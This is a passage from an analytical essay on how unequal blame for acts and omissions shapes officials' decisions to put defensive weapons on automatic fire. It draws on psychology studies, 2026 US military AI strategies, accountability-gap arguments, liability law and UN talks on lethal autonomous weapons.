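Haidt, in *Research and Publications by Jonathan Haidt*, writes that the difference in how people judge acts and omissions "goes away" when the role requires someone to look out for the victim. The paper's abstract reports only that the difference was greater in low-responsibility roles. Even if the stronger claim is right, an official in such a role is blamed equally for acts and omissions. He then has k = 1, and if he is fully answerable for the machine, he decides exactly as the neutral judge would. A duty to defend can therefore remove the pressure towards too little automation without creating any pressure towards too much.

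The duty also covers the navy's own pilots, whom the gun might kill, but not the passengers of a foreign airliner. Baron describes an experiment by Baron and Miller about whether a person is obliged to donate bone marrow to someone who needs a transplant. American students thought the obligation much stronger when the patient was the donor's cousin than when the patient was a stranger. Indian students were more likely to think donation obligatory even for someone on the other side of the world, and family ties made less difference to them. If an American official answers to people who think like the American students, duty will favour automation most strongly when the gun protects compatriots and endangers strangers.

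Higher rank also attracts more blame. Willemsen, Newen and Kaspar (2018), in *A new look at the attribution of moral responsibility*, told 209 online participants about a company that installs a cheaper spare part, which saves money but harms the environment. The manager either made the decision himself or left it to a technician. Participants blamed the manager more than the technician in both cases, and about as much for the technician's decision as for his own. Yet when the technician decided, they saw no clear difference in how far each had caused the harm. When the part helped the environment instead, they gave the technician more of the praise.

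An admiral who leaves the choice of mode to his captains may be in the manager's position, blamed for their failures and given little credit for the missiles they stop. This would make him anxious about blame, but it doesn't determine which loss he fears more, since his rank would expose him to blame for either. The blame ratio falls below 1 only if something makes failing to act look worse than acting.

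### Norm theory

Omission bias varies by scenario. Baron reports that over 90% of subjects showed it in a scenario where refusing to shoot one prisoner led to the deaths of three others, and that none showed it in a scenario where a person failed to prevent a crime after helping to plan it.

Norm theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed in 1986, offers an explanation for some of this variation. *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making* (Feldman, Kutscher and Yay, 2020) uses it to connect many findings about action and inaction. According to the theory, people react more strongly to a bad outcome when they can easily imagine a different one, and they find it easier to imagine something usual in place of something unusual than the reverse. Suppose two people have a car accident on the way home, one on his regular route and the other on a new road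 he tried for a change of scenery. Most people think the second driver feels worse, because they can easily picture him taking his normal route.

On this account, people blame departures from what they expected. They usually react more strongly to harm from action because doing nothing is usually normal. When they expect action, harm from inaction should provoke the stronger reaction. Either firing a gun or holding fire may therefore attract more blame, depending on which people expected.

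Feldman and colleagues distinguish three kinds of normality: what a person has done before, what the situation or role leads others to expect, and what people in the same position generally do. These can add up. Suppose a captain in the Red Sea turns off his ship's automatic gun during a week of missile attacks. If his ship has used the gun all month and every other ship in the group keeps its gun on automatic, he departs from all three kinds of normality.

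The same review points out that Kahneman and Miller did not explain why inaction should be the normal course, and that they left the word "normal" vague. If a researcher decides what was normal only after seeing whom people blamed, their theory can fit any result. To use it to predict an official's behaviour, a researcher has to establish, before anything goes wrong, what his superiors and the public expect of him.

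### Regret after an earlier loss

Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues (2002), in *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret*, did set the expectation in advance, by changing what had happened before the decision. They asked 165 Dutch students to choose which of two football coaches felt more regret after both their teams lost 3–0. One coach had fielded three new players for the match and the other had kept his team the same.

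When the story gave no earlier result, 41 of 55 students said the coach who had changed his team would feel more regret. When both teams had won their previous match 4–0, 50 of 55 said so. But when both had lost it 4–0, 37 of 55 chose the coach who had changed nothing. The earlier defeat gave both coaches a reason to change their teams, so the one who didn't had more to regret.

To measure the judgment of blame as well as the feeling of regret, a second experiment also asked 75 students to rate each coach's responsibility for the defeat from 1 to 7. After an earlier loss, the students gave the passive coach an average of 5.2 and the active coach 3.2. With no earlier result, they rated both at 4.0. After an earlier win, they rated the active coach at 4.6 and the passive coach at 2.9. The responsibility ratings accounted statistically for the effect of the earlier result on regret.

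The third experiment is the most relevant to attacks. Both amateur teams had lost their previous match, either to another amateur team or to a leading professional club. After a defeat by amateurs, 42 of 50 students held the passive coach more responsible for the next defeat. After a defeat by professionals, only 28 of 50 did, which is not clearly different from an even split. Losing to a far stronger side gave little evidence of whether the team needed changing. Similarly, an official who keeps manual mode may face little criticism after an attack too large for any gun to stop, but a great deal after a single slow drone gets through.

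The students in these studies judged imaginary coaches in stories where nobody dies, so their judgements may not match those of a board of inquiry. The findings also don't imply that fear of failing to act always leads to more automation. A coach can meet people's expectations by making a change, but the change people expect of a navy depends on its last loss. The obvious change is to automatic fire after a missile gets past a manual gun, and back to manual after an automatic gun shoots down a friendly helicopter. If officials respond to the last loss in this way, fear of failing to act makes them automate too much after the first kind of loss and too little after the second.

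### Goalkeepers who dive

Professionals with a lot at stake may also prefer action to inaction when action is the norm. Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues (2007), in *Action Bias among Elite Soccer Goalkeepers*, studied penalty kicks. The ball reaches the goal in 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, so the goalkeeper generally has to choose what to do before he can see where it is going. An official who sets a gun's mode before any missile appears has much more time to think, but also chooses without knowing what is coming.

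The researchers collected recordings of 311 penalties from top leagues and championships and had three judges record where each ball went and what the goalkeeper did. They excluded balls that missed the goal and cases where the judges disagreed too widely, which left 286 penalties. Goalkeepers dived to one side in 93.7% of these. They saved 14.2% of penalties when they dived left and 12.6% when they dived right, but 33.3% when they stayed in the centre.

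Bar-Eli and colleagues explain this with norm theory. Goalkeepers normally dive, so one who dives the wrong way is seen as unlucky, while one who stands still as the ball goes into the corner appears not to have tried. Goalkeepers therefore dive, even if standing still would stop more goals.

They also surveyed 32 leading goalkeepers in Israel, of whom 25 regarded diving as more normal than staying in the centre. The evidence on feelings was weaker. When asked how bad they would feel about conceding a goal after diving or after staying in the centre, 17 rated the outcomes equally, 15 of them giving the maximum rating. Of the other 15 goalkeepers, 11 would feel worse after staying in the centre and four after diving, a difference that falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

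The 33.3% figure is also uncertain, because it comes from six saves in only 18 attempts. In ten of those, the kicker happened to aim at the centre, roughly twice the usual share. If the goalkeepers who stayed put had faced the average mix of kicks and still saved 60% of the central ones, they would have saved about 17% overall, not far above the 13% saved by diving. *Should I stay or should I go?* disputes the conclusion outright, using the original data, an older dataset and 1,043 penalties from the German Bundesliga.

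Bar-Eli and colleagues acknowledge that staying in the centre is the goalkeeper's better choice only while kickers aim as they do now. If goalkeepers often stood still, kickers would aim at the corners. An enemy can adapt too. If a ship always fires automatically, an attacker may send cheap decoys or fly drones close to civilian aircraft, so a record of past attacks can overstate how well automatic fire will work in the next one.

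The study therefore can't establish how often goalkeepers choose badly. It does support the idea that experts regard one option as normal and expect to feel worse if they fail after choosing the other. Such a norm also sustains itself, because the more goalkeepers dive, the more conspicuous standing still becomes and the harder it is for the next goalkeeper to choose.

### When automatic fire is the default

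Fleets can develop the same kind of norm from what other ships do as well as from standing orders. Once most captains in a group use automatic mode, a captain who turns it off attracts attention. Feldman and colleagues treat defaults as this kind of reference point, so that changing a default looks like a stronger departure from the norm than keeping it.

Suppose, in a variation on the earlier model, that people blame an official 2.5 times as much for a death that follows from changing the default as for one that follows from keeping it. If manual mode is the default, an own-system death after a switch to automatic brings 2.5 units of blame and an enemy loss brings one, so the blame ratio is 2.5. In case A, the official rejects the life-saving defence because it would avoid 6 units of blame for enemy losses but bring 2.5 × 3 = 7.5 units for own-system deaths.

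With automatic mode as the default, the ratio is inverted. A death caused by the enemy after a switch to manual now brings 2.5 units of blame, and a death from the navy's own gun brings one, so r = 1/2.5 = 0.4. In case B the official keeps the automatic defence, because 3 is more than 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, even though this means a net loss of three lives a year. The same official, answering to the same public, makes both mistakes, each time by keeping the default.

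The ratio probably doesn't reverse completely, because observers will still see the gun as the cause of the pilot's death. Deaths caused by a navy's own system may therefore keep some of their extra blame whatever the standing orders. But a change of default can still greatly affect the official's decision, and a navy can make one for reasons unrelated to blame, such as a temporary order during an unusually dangerous month. If the order has no end date, some captain will eventually have to take responsibility for ending it.

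### Blame avoidance after an attack

Political scientists have studied the same fear among elected officials. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), Kent Weaver argued that politicians often care more about avoiding blame than about claiming credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to equal gains. In *The Blame Game* (2011), Christopher Hood grouped their methods of avoiding blame into three kinds, which are arguing about what happened and whose fault it was, handing risky decisions to other people or organisations, and choosing policies and procedures that leave them least exposed. An official who follows an approved standing order is using the third kind, because he can point to the order afterwards.

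Under this theory, whether officials prefer action can depend on whether an attack has already happened. Before any attack, an official who switches a fleet to automatic fire takes on the risk of an accident and gets little in return, since nobody can identify the sailors he will save. After an attack, relatives and reporters want to know what he has changed. He now has to justify keeping manual mode, and a second loss would look like a failure to learn from the first. Bar-Eli and colleagues conjecture that governments and central banks behave like this when the economy does badly. These institutions may change a policy even if the change is not worth its risks, because they can say later that they tried something.

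If this view is right, automation will come in bursts after successful enemy attacks, and officials will favour changes that people can see. It is harder to tell whether such a burst is a mistake, because officials may also learn something from the attack. They may find that the enemy has better missiles than the navy thought, or that the navy's own operators take longer to respond than they did in exercises. In either case, they should raise their estimate of the lives that automatic fire would save. Blame avoidance is the better explanation when officials automate after an attack from which they learned nothing new, or extend automatic fire to ships that face no comparable threat.

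### What voters reward

In a related study, *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American election results with federal spending on natural disasters, separating money for relief after a disaster from money for preparing beforehand. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief but not for preparedness, even though a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about 15 dollars of later damage, by Healy and Malhotra's estimate.

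An automatic gun is a form of preparedness, so the result casts some doubt on the claim that fear of an undefended attack drives officials to automate in advance. If voters treat missile defence as they treat floods, a politician gains little by having the gun on before the first missile arrives and more by being seen to respond afterwards. Fear of failing to defend would then produce too little automation before a loss and possibly too much after it.

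The comparison has limits. People know when they have received relief money, but they can easily overlook a levee that holds. A gun that shoots down a missile is much more visible, so voters may reward a successful defence even though they don't reward spending on preparing one. The study also measured rewards for spending, whereas an official who fears an inquiry is worried about punishment. Voters who give no credit for preparedness might still punish its absence after a ship has burned. Admirals also don't stand for election, although the ministers above them usually answer to people who do.

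### The American strategies of 2026

Governments can also tell officials directly which failure to fear. The Department of War (2026), as the American Department of Defense now calls itself, did this in a memorandum on artificial intelligence that the Secretary signed on 9 January. The memorandum describes military AI as a race and concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how far an AI system does what the people who deploy it want. The memorandum doesn't define the term or quantify either risk.

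Much of the document is about removing reasons for delay. It tells officials to approach trade-offs between risks "as if we were at war". It sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not fixed by statute, and requires the department to be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of public release. Anyone who denies a data request from the department's chief AI office must justify the denial to a senior official within seven days. The memorandum on counter-drone weapons similarly puts the burden of explanation on whoever refuses.

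The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that Hung Cao, the acting Secretary of the Navy, has since signed a "Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence" that adopts the same trade-off for the Navy and Marine Corps. The strategy calls for language models and AI agents aboard warships that can work when the enemy jams communications. An "AI War Council" would approve wartime changes to deployment rules in advance. The main measure of success is the average time from capturing new data to producing a military response or adaptation from it.

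Neither strategy orders officers to switch guns to automatic. The Department of War's memorandum covers office software as well as weapons, and its unclassified text doesn't discuss human approval to fire. The closest item is a project to develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the steps between finding a target and striking it. A department can adopt such tools quickly and still require a person to authorise each shot. But an officer who has read that slowness is the greater risk may reasonably expect his superiors to judge a slow defence more harshly than a mistaken one, which would lower his blame ratio.

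### Bias or estimate

The sentence about imperfect alignment could be true. A neutral judge who counts every death once would also choose speed if delay killed more people than mistakes did. Its defenders can point out that advantages accumulate. According to The Decoder, the Navy argues in its strategy that the force that learns and adapts fastest will dominate a long conflict. Suppose each round of learning makes a fleet 5% better at stopping drones. After a year, a fleet that completes a round every month is about 80% better (1.05¹²), while one that completes a round every quarter is only about 22% better (1.05⁴). Delaying for a few months to avoid a small risk could then leave a fleet much less able to stop drones.

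On the evidence so far, I think the department's best defence is that its officials started out too cautious.

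## The view that machines let officials escape responsibility

Urging officials to hurry will have little effect if they expect to be blamed for every mistake the machine makes, but some critics of autonomous weapons think they will seldom be blamed. When an operator shoots down an airliner by mistake, investigators can question him and the officers who gave him his orders, but when software picks the target and fires, everyone involved can blame somebody else or the software. In the model, this means a low value of s, the share of the blame for a machine's error that falls on the official. A low s reduces his blame ratio, and he may adopt a defence that causes more deaths than it prevents because he will bear little of the blame for its errors.

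An accountability gap can mean that nobody deserves blame or that nobody receives it. Philosophers have mostly argued about who deserves blame, but an official who wants to avoid it cares only about who receives it. The people who deserve blame may not be the ones who receive it, since an inquiry may blame an operator who did nothing wrong or overlook a minister who was at fault.

### Why nobody seems responsible

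Andreas Matthias gave the argument its general form in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the ordinary condition that a person is responsible for what a machine does only if he knows enough to predict its behaviour and can control it. If a factory press crushes someone's hand while working as its manual describes, the operator is responsible, but if the press does something the manual rules out, the manufacturer is responsible.

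Matthias then argues that machines that learn while in use break this arrangement. Their behaviour depends partly on what they have learned since leaving the factory, so the manufacturer can't predict it. The operator can't either, because he never sees the rules the machine has formed. If society uses such machines anyway, nobody will meet the condition for some of the harm they do.

Robert Sparrow applies this reasoning to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He adds the premise that an army may fight justly only if someone can take responsibility for the deaths it causes. He then imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers trying to surrender, and considers who might be responsible.

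The programmer is responsible if he was negligent. But if he warned the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong people, the army took the risk. The more the system decides for itself, the less its decisions are his. Sparrow compares blaming the programmer for them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commander sent the aircraft out, and armies already hold commanders responsible for stray artillery shells. Sparrow thinks holding commanders responsible becomes unfair as weapons gain autonomy, because their orders no longer determine which targets the weapons attack.

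That leaves the machine, which made the choice. Sparrow argues that to hold someone responsible is to regard them as someone who could be punished, and that a machine that can't suffer can't be punished. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. He compares the weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for adults to control them fully but don't understand enough to bear full responsibility.

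Matthias's argument fits some defensive weapons badly. A gun that fires at anything approaching above a set speed doesn't learn in use, and an engineer can work out in advance how it will respond to a given radar track. Software trained on thousands of recordings to tell aircraft from missiles is harder to predict, even if it stops learning before the navy installs it.

Yet an official who cannot predict a particular error can still know roughly how often errors will occur. Suppose a system fires by mistake at one in every 100,000 airliners it tracks, and a fleet's systems track 24,000 airliners a year. The chance that the fleet shoots down at least one is about 21% in a year and 70% over five years. An official who has seen these figures and authorises automatic fire has accepted that risk, and people can reasonably ask him to justify it.

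This reply to Sparrow is strong only where the official knows the rate. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) points out that engineers estimate accuracy from a sample of data, which may not show how the system will behave in new circumstances. (AWS stands for autonomous weapon systems.) An official who relies on tests over open ocean may know little about the danger in a crowded strait. His fault, if any, is then his failure to ask for better tests.

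### An interceptor destroys an airliner

A hypothetical incident can show whom the law would hold responsible. A destroyer in a busy strait has been under missile attack for a week. An admiral permits automatic fire, and the captain switches it on. The ship's software mistakes a descending airliner for a cruise missile. The operator has nine seconds to stop the launch but does nothing, and an interceptor destroys the airliner, killing 180 people.

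Investigators then find three earlier failures. The contractor had trained the software on very few recordings of descending airliners. A civilian official had read this in a test report and approved the system anyway. The captain knew the ship's feed of civil flight data had been down since the morning.

A war crimes prosecutor would have great difficulty with this case. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, it is a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. The accused must generally mean to cause the result, or know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. Nobody on the ship meant to kill passengers. The official knew of a risk, but it was small for any one flight. The captain and the operator, if they considered the contact at all, thought it was a missile, and an honest mistake of fact can defeat the charge.

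Some judges have accepted less than intent. In the Galić case of 2003, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness towards civilians could be enough. Under that standard, a prosecutor might charge the captain and the official, because each knew of a specific danger and carried on. Bo expects courts to move in this direction and ask whether the accused could have foreseen and understood the risk.

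Apart from the question of intent, Bo says it is unclear whether an attack caused by a software failure counts as an act of the person using the software. A prosecutor who charged the programmer would also have to connect the death to a decision the programmer made years earlier, perhaps in another country, and might find that nobody can reconstruct why the software misread the track. When Bo wrote in 2025, no court had tried anyone for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system.

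Ordinary military law has a lower standard for guilt, and an American court-martial can convict a service member of dereliction of duty for simple neglect. That might cover the captain's failure to deal with the missing flight data. The court could also consider whether the operator should have stopped the launch. But it generally has no jurisdiction over a civilian official in the Pentagon or the contractor's engineers, so some of the people who gave the crew the system generally can't face the charge that is easiest to prove.

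### Command responsibility

Many lawyers would try to hold the admiral responsible. A commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The rule applies even if he ordered nothing, so it seems well suited to a weapon that acts by itself.

An admiral can be guilty of failing to prevent a crime only if somebody under his command committed one. Software has no intentions, so it can't commit a crime, and unless the captain or the operator is guilty, there was no crime for the admiral to prevent. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* describes autonomous weapons as subordinates within a military hierarchy. That may fairly describe how a staff uses them, but it wouldn't satisfy a criminal court.

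The admiral could still be guilty because of his own conduct, for example if he ordered automatic fire knowing that the system couldn't tell airliners from missiles. He would then be responsible for giving a bad order, as he would be with any other weapon.

### States, manufacturers and immunity

The state is much easier to hold responsible than any individual. A government is responsible in international law for what its armed forces do, even if no one can prove a crime. The law of war requires it to take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and a treaty on civil aviation forbids it to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight. With the flight data missing and the test report on file, the government would find it hard to argue that its crew took all feasible precautions and made a reasonable mistake.

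Oxford Political Review uses landmines as a precedent. A mine explodes without anybody choosing the victim, sometimes years after the soldiers who laid it have left. A commission that settled claims from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia awarded Ethiopia $1.5 million for deaths and injuries from mines. According to Oxford Political Review, the commission held Eritrea responsible for having laid the mines despite the lack of human oversight.

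A state that pays compensation doesn't necessarily punish any official. After USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States paid $61.8 million from public funds for the families of the Iranian victims, without accepting legal responsibility. Such a payment raises an official's blame ratio only if his superiors blame him for the cost.

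The families might instead sue the manufacturer for a defective product. In a very similar case, *Koohi v. United States* (1992), relatives of people killed on Flight 655 sued the government and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis combat system. A federal appeals court dismissed both claims because Congress has kept the government's immunity for combat activities in wartime, and the judges extended similar protection to the companies.

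Manufacturers have a further defence, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) after a Marine helicopter pilot drowned. A contractor escapes liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers it knew about that the government didn't. Because the official in the invented incident had read the warning, the test report would probably help the contractor, even though it makes the official look worse.

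Suing the official personally would probably fail too. When a federal employee causes harm within the scope of his job, the government usually takes his place as defendant, and the combat exception then defeats the claim. Foreign courts also generally recognise immunity for official acts, although lawyers dispute how far it extends to war crimes. If the interceptor had killed one of the navy's own pilots, his family's claim would also be barred because American courts don't allow claims against the government for deaths that arise from military service.

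The families would therefore probably lose in American courts, whether they sued the government, the manufacturer or the official. Their own governments would have a better claim against the United States under international law. An official who is safe from the courts may still have much to fear, because inquiries can end careers without a trial.

### Whether the gap lies in the law

Kevin Jon Heller, a lawyer to whom Bo is replying, objects that this gap in responsibility is not new. As Bo reports his argument, a soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank commits no war crime, and neither does one who fires a normally reliable missile that malfunctions. Heller argues that autonomous weapons create a problem only if they widen the gap. He expects them to make fewer mistakes than soldiers, and so to leave fewer deaths for which no one is held responsible.

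This objection is right that a machine's error can be an accident. If engineers tested the interceptor thoroughly, the flight data was working and the operator had no time to react, perhaps nobody deserves punishment. The families would still need an explanation and money, but punishing somebody just to have a culprit would be unjust.

The comparison is hard to make, however, because, as Bo points out, statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, so nobody can easily show which gap is larger. States also disagree about how many errors to tolerate. She says preventing false positives, such as an airliner taken for a missile, is arguably as important as preventing false negatives, such as a missile taken for an airliner. A single accuracy figure doesn't show how a system trades one kind of error for the other, which is what an official has to decide.

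Bo accepts that a gap already exists but denies that it's inevitable. She gives several causes, including criminal law aimed mainly at intended harm, a lack of political will to deal with unintended harm, and a belief that some mistakes are bound to happen. The invented incident supports her. A prosecutor could not easily prove a war crime, but the navy could still discipline the captain, and a minister could dismiss the official who ignored the report.

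Other critics, including Oxford Political Review, argue that the political officials and generals who adopt autonomous weapons should answer for the results, because the weapons do not buy or program themselves. This answers Sparrow's complaint about fairness reasonably well. A captain who has just received an unfamiliar system may have little control over it, but senior officials controlled whether to buy it, how to test it and where to use it.

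Officials who field a weapon are answerable for the risk they chose, but I think this reply needs a limit, because they may have chosen well. In case A, automatic fire adds three deaths a year from the system's own failures and still saves three lives overall. An official who is penalised for every one of those extra deaths and gets no credit for the deaths prevented will turn the defence down.

Bo proposes tracing errors through the whole system of people and machines. People shape the software through the data they collect and label, and the software shapes what operators see and decide. She uses the idea of a forced error, which is a mistake that a person does make but that earlier failures made inevitable. The operator in the invented incident may have made one when he didn't stop the launch, since he had nine seconds, no flight data and a screen that showed a missile.

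Tracing the error this way leads from the operator to the captain, the official and the contractor. It explains the deaths better than stopping at the person closest to them, but it may also show that all four share the fault modestly and that none did anything bad enough to be a crime. An inquiry can recommend changes for all four, but a criminal court has to convict individuals. As an investigation includes more people, each can more easily feel that the others were more to blame.

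### What officials must sign before fielding

One way round this difficulty is to decide who is responsible before anything goes wrong. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, DoDD 3000.09, partly does this. For weapons that need senior review, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development begins. The same officials must approve it again before fielding, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research.

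Before a weapon is fielded, these reviewers must be satisfied that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, that realistic tests have shown how the system performs, and that safeguards and training are adequate. Lawyers must also review the weapon. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent, but not the legal review. The people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon must then take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the weapon's safety rules.

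An investigator can therefore find out who approved a reviewed weapon and what evidence they had. But the interceptor in the invented incident would probably be exempt, because it is an operator-supervised system that defends a crewed ship. It would still need testing and legal review, but not the three senior signatures. The directive is therefore weakest on this point for the kind of weapon whose mode a captain chooses.

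It also sets no penalty for a reviewer who approves a bad system, and no rule for dividing responsibility when a weapon passes review and then fails. A signature can even protect the signer, since he can show that he followed the procedure.

The current directive dates from January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. The White House ordered another revision in 2026, but no revised directive appears to be public. A new version could easily widen the exemption, for instance, or give the decision to fewer people.

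### Cheap for officials and dangerous for operators

Blame that doesn't reach senior officials may fall on an operator with less power. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this operator a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name, after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator instead protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

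Her cases include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its speed sensors iced over, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots used to automation at high altitude lost control of the aircraft. Bo cites Elish's broader finding that in aviation, responsibility stayed with the pilot while automated systems took over more of the control.

Similarly, after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she was partly to blame. They also criticised Uber for failing to guard against inattention, which is to be expected when a person's job is to watch a machine that nearly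 always works.

Supervised automation puts a gun's operator in the same position. Because he can stop the system, an inquiry can ask why he didn't. Bo expects criminal cases to concern omissions more often, since people will mostly supervise and their typical failure will be not intervening. The usual leniency towards omissions may not help an operator whose one duty was to act. He can protect himself from blame by stopping the gun whenever he is unsure, but then a missile may get through.

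Human approval doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bo cites a report by the magazine +972 on Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as possible targets. One source said that personnel often rubber-stamped its choices and spent about 20 seconds on each before authorising a bombing. A person who approves targets at that speed has very little control over who is targeted, but an investigation would find his name beside each decision.

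The same gap can therefore push officials and operators in opposite directions. Suppose people judge harmful acts three times as harshly as omissions (k = 3), and the senior official receives a tenth of the blame for machine errors while the operator receives eight tenths. If each expects one unit of blame for a death caused by the enemy, the official's blame ratio is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 and the operator's is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4.

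| | Official (r = 0.3) | Operator (r = 2.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Case A: automation saves 3 lives | Wants it on (6 > 0.9) | Wants it off (6 < 7.2) |
| Case B: automation costs 3 lives | Wants it on (3 > 1.8) | Wants it off (3 < 14.4) |

The official orders automatic fire in both cases, and the operator would rather switch it off in both. If the operator does switch it off, three more people die each year in case A and three fewer in case B. An outsider who sees only that the fleet is buying automatic guns might conclude that unequal blame has led to too much automation, even though the guns are in manual mode most of the time.

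The operator's preference for manual control in case A is narrow. Under manual control, he gives the order that causes the remaining own-system death, and may receive all three units of blame for it. If he does, his total is 13 units under manual control (10 + 3) and 13.6 under automatic (4 + 2.4 × 4). If he received slightly less of the blame for the machine's errors, he would prefer automatic fire, because he would no longer be giving the order to fire himself.

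An operator may also care more about surviving than about an inquiry. The operator of a ship's gun will be aboard if a missile hits, so he has a strong reason to leave the gun on. Resistance to automation is more likely among operators who guard other people from a safe distance, such as the crew of a battery protecting a town far behind the front.

All of this depends on how much of the blame for a machine's error each person receives, which has to be measured in experiments on public blame. The legal routes suggest only that some people are likely to receive more than others.

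### The 2026 Review Conference

Governments have discussed these problems for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Between 2024 and 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems drew up elements that a future agreement might contain. According to a United Nations transcript produced by speech recognition, the chair told delegates that what matters is what a system can do, regardless of its intended use. On that reading, the elements appear to cover a ship's gun with an automatic mode.

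The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, had a section on accountability. States and individuals would remain responsible at all times for their decisions about lethal autonomous weapons, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. States would have to ensure individual accountability, including by operating the weapons within a responsible human chain of command. They would also need effective ways to investigate possible violations of the law of war, and would have to provide understandable controls, instructions and training.

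These provisions would deny officials the excuse that the machine did it, but would not settle which of the contractor, the official, the captain and the operator was to blame. The measures on training and controls would help the operator somewhat, because an inquiry could ask whether his superiors had given him a real chance to understand the system. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed the section but argued that meaningful accountability is possible only where people have meaningful control.

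Negotiators weakened the draft in its last days. A July version had required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). On 3 September the chair presented a revision that softened two paragraphs, apparently those on suppressing violations and investigating incidents. In an automatic transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he says he wanted to reflect countries' differing obligations and avoid interfering in their internal affairs.

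The experts adopted their report by consensus at the end of that week. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), it no longer mentioned traceability, the three related requirements, or the design and development of the weapons. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening it. Without traceability, investigators of the invented incident may be unable to establish why the software misread the airliner. If the text covers only use, attention falls on the captain and the operator rather than on the contractor's choice of training data.

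The adopted elements probably kept the principle that responsibility stays with people. According to another United Nations transcript, one delegation praised the principle in the late draft. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that the chair later told a preparatory meeting that the adopted elements include measures on responsibility and accountability. But the elements are not binding, and before they were adopted, Türkiye stated for the record that it regarded them as creating no new legal obligations and read "must" as referring only to obligations each state already had.

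The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other organisations had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Governments instead gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an instrument whose legal status remains open. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference chose "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate". The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement.

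Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the new mandate a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible, while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The experts are to recommend in 2028 what legal form the instrument should take. Anews notes that because the convention works by consensus, individual countries can block a proposal that many others support.

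## The view that the unequal standards are justified

Calling unequal blame a distortion relies on the model's neutral judge, who counts every death equally. Some philosophers and judges reject this way of counting. If it is worse for a government to kill a pilot than to fail to save a sailor, people may be right to judge an official more harshly for the pilot's death. Calling their judgment a bias assumes that killing the pilot is no worse, which is the point in dispute.

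The model can allow for this. Let w be the moral weight of one own-system death, measured in deaths at the enemy's hands. A judge who accepts that weight automates if

E > w × S.

The neutral judge gives the deaths that automation adds the same weight as the deaths it prevents, so w = 1. In case A, automation prevents six deaths and adds three. A judge with w = 2.5 rejects it because the three added deaths count as 7.5, which is more than six. An official with a blame ratio of r = 3 rejects it too, and on this view he has made no mistake, although w measures how bad the deaths are and r measures the consequences for him. People who think w is above 1 appeal to the difference between doing and allowing harm, the state's control over its own weapons, the good effects of blame, and the trust that people place in their defenders.

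### Doing harm and allowing it

In a 1984 essay, the philosopher Philippa Foot imagined people driving to save five others from a rising tide. She thought it was permissible for them to leave behind one person who needed rescuing elsewhere, but not to drive over someone trapped on the only road to the five. One person dies and five live either way. Foot thought the difference was whether the rescuers start the sequence of events that kills him or only allow one already under way to continue. By that distinction, the enemy starts the sequence when its missile hits a ship, while the navy starts it when the ship's gun kills a friendly pilot.

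Foot's distinction between doing and allowing harm differs from the one between acts and omissions, as Youngjae Lee (2011) stresses in *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State*. People can allow harm by acting. If a captain turns off his ship's automatic gun and an enemy missile then hits the ship, he has acted, but he has allowed the harm rather than done it. So omission bias shifts with the default, but Foot's distinction gives much the same answer whichever mode the standing orders prescribe.

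People can also do harm without acting. In 1989, Warren Quinn described a rescue train running on automatic control. The driver sees a man trapped on the track and could brake, but lets the train run because he wants to reach the five people ahead. Quinn counted this as doing harm because the driver intends the train to keep moving. By the same reasoning, an operator kills the crew of a friendly helicopter if he sees it on his screen and lets the gun fire because he wants to keep the ship protected.

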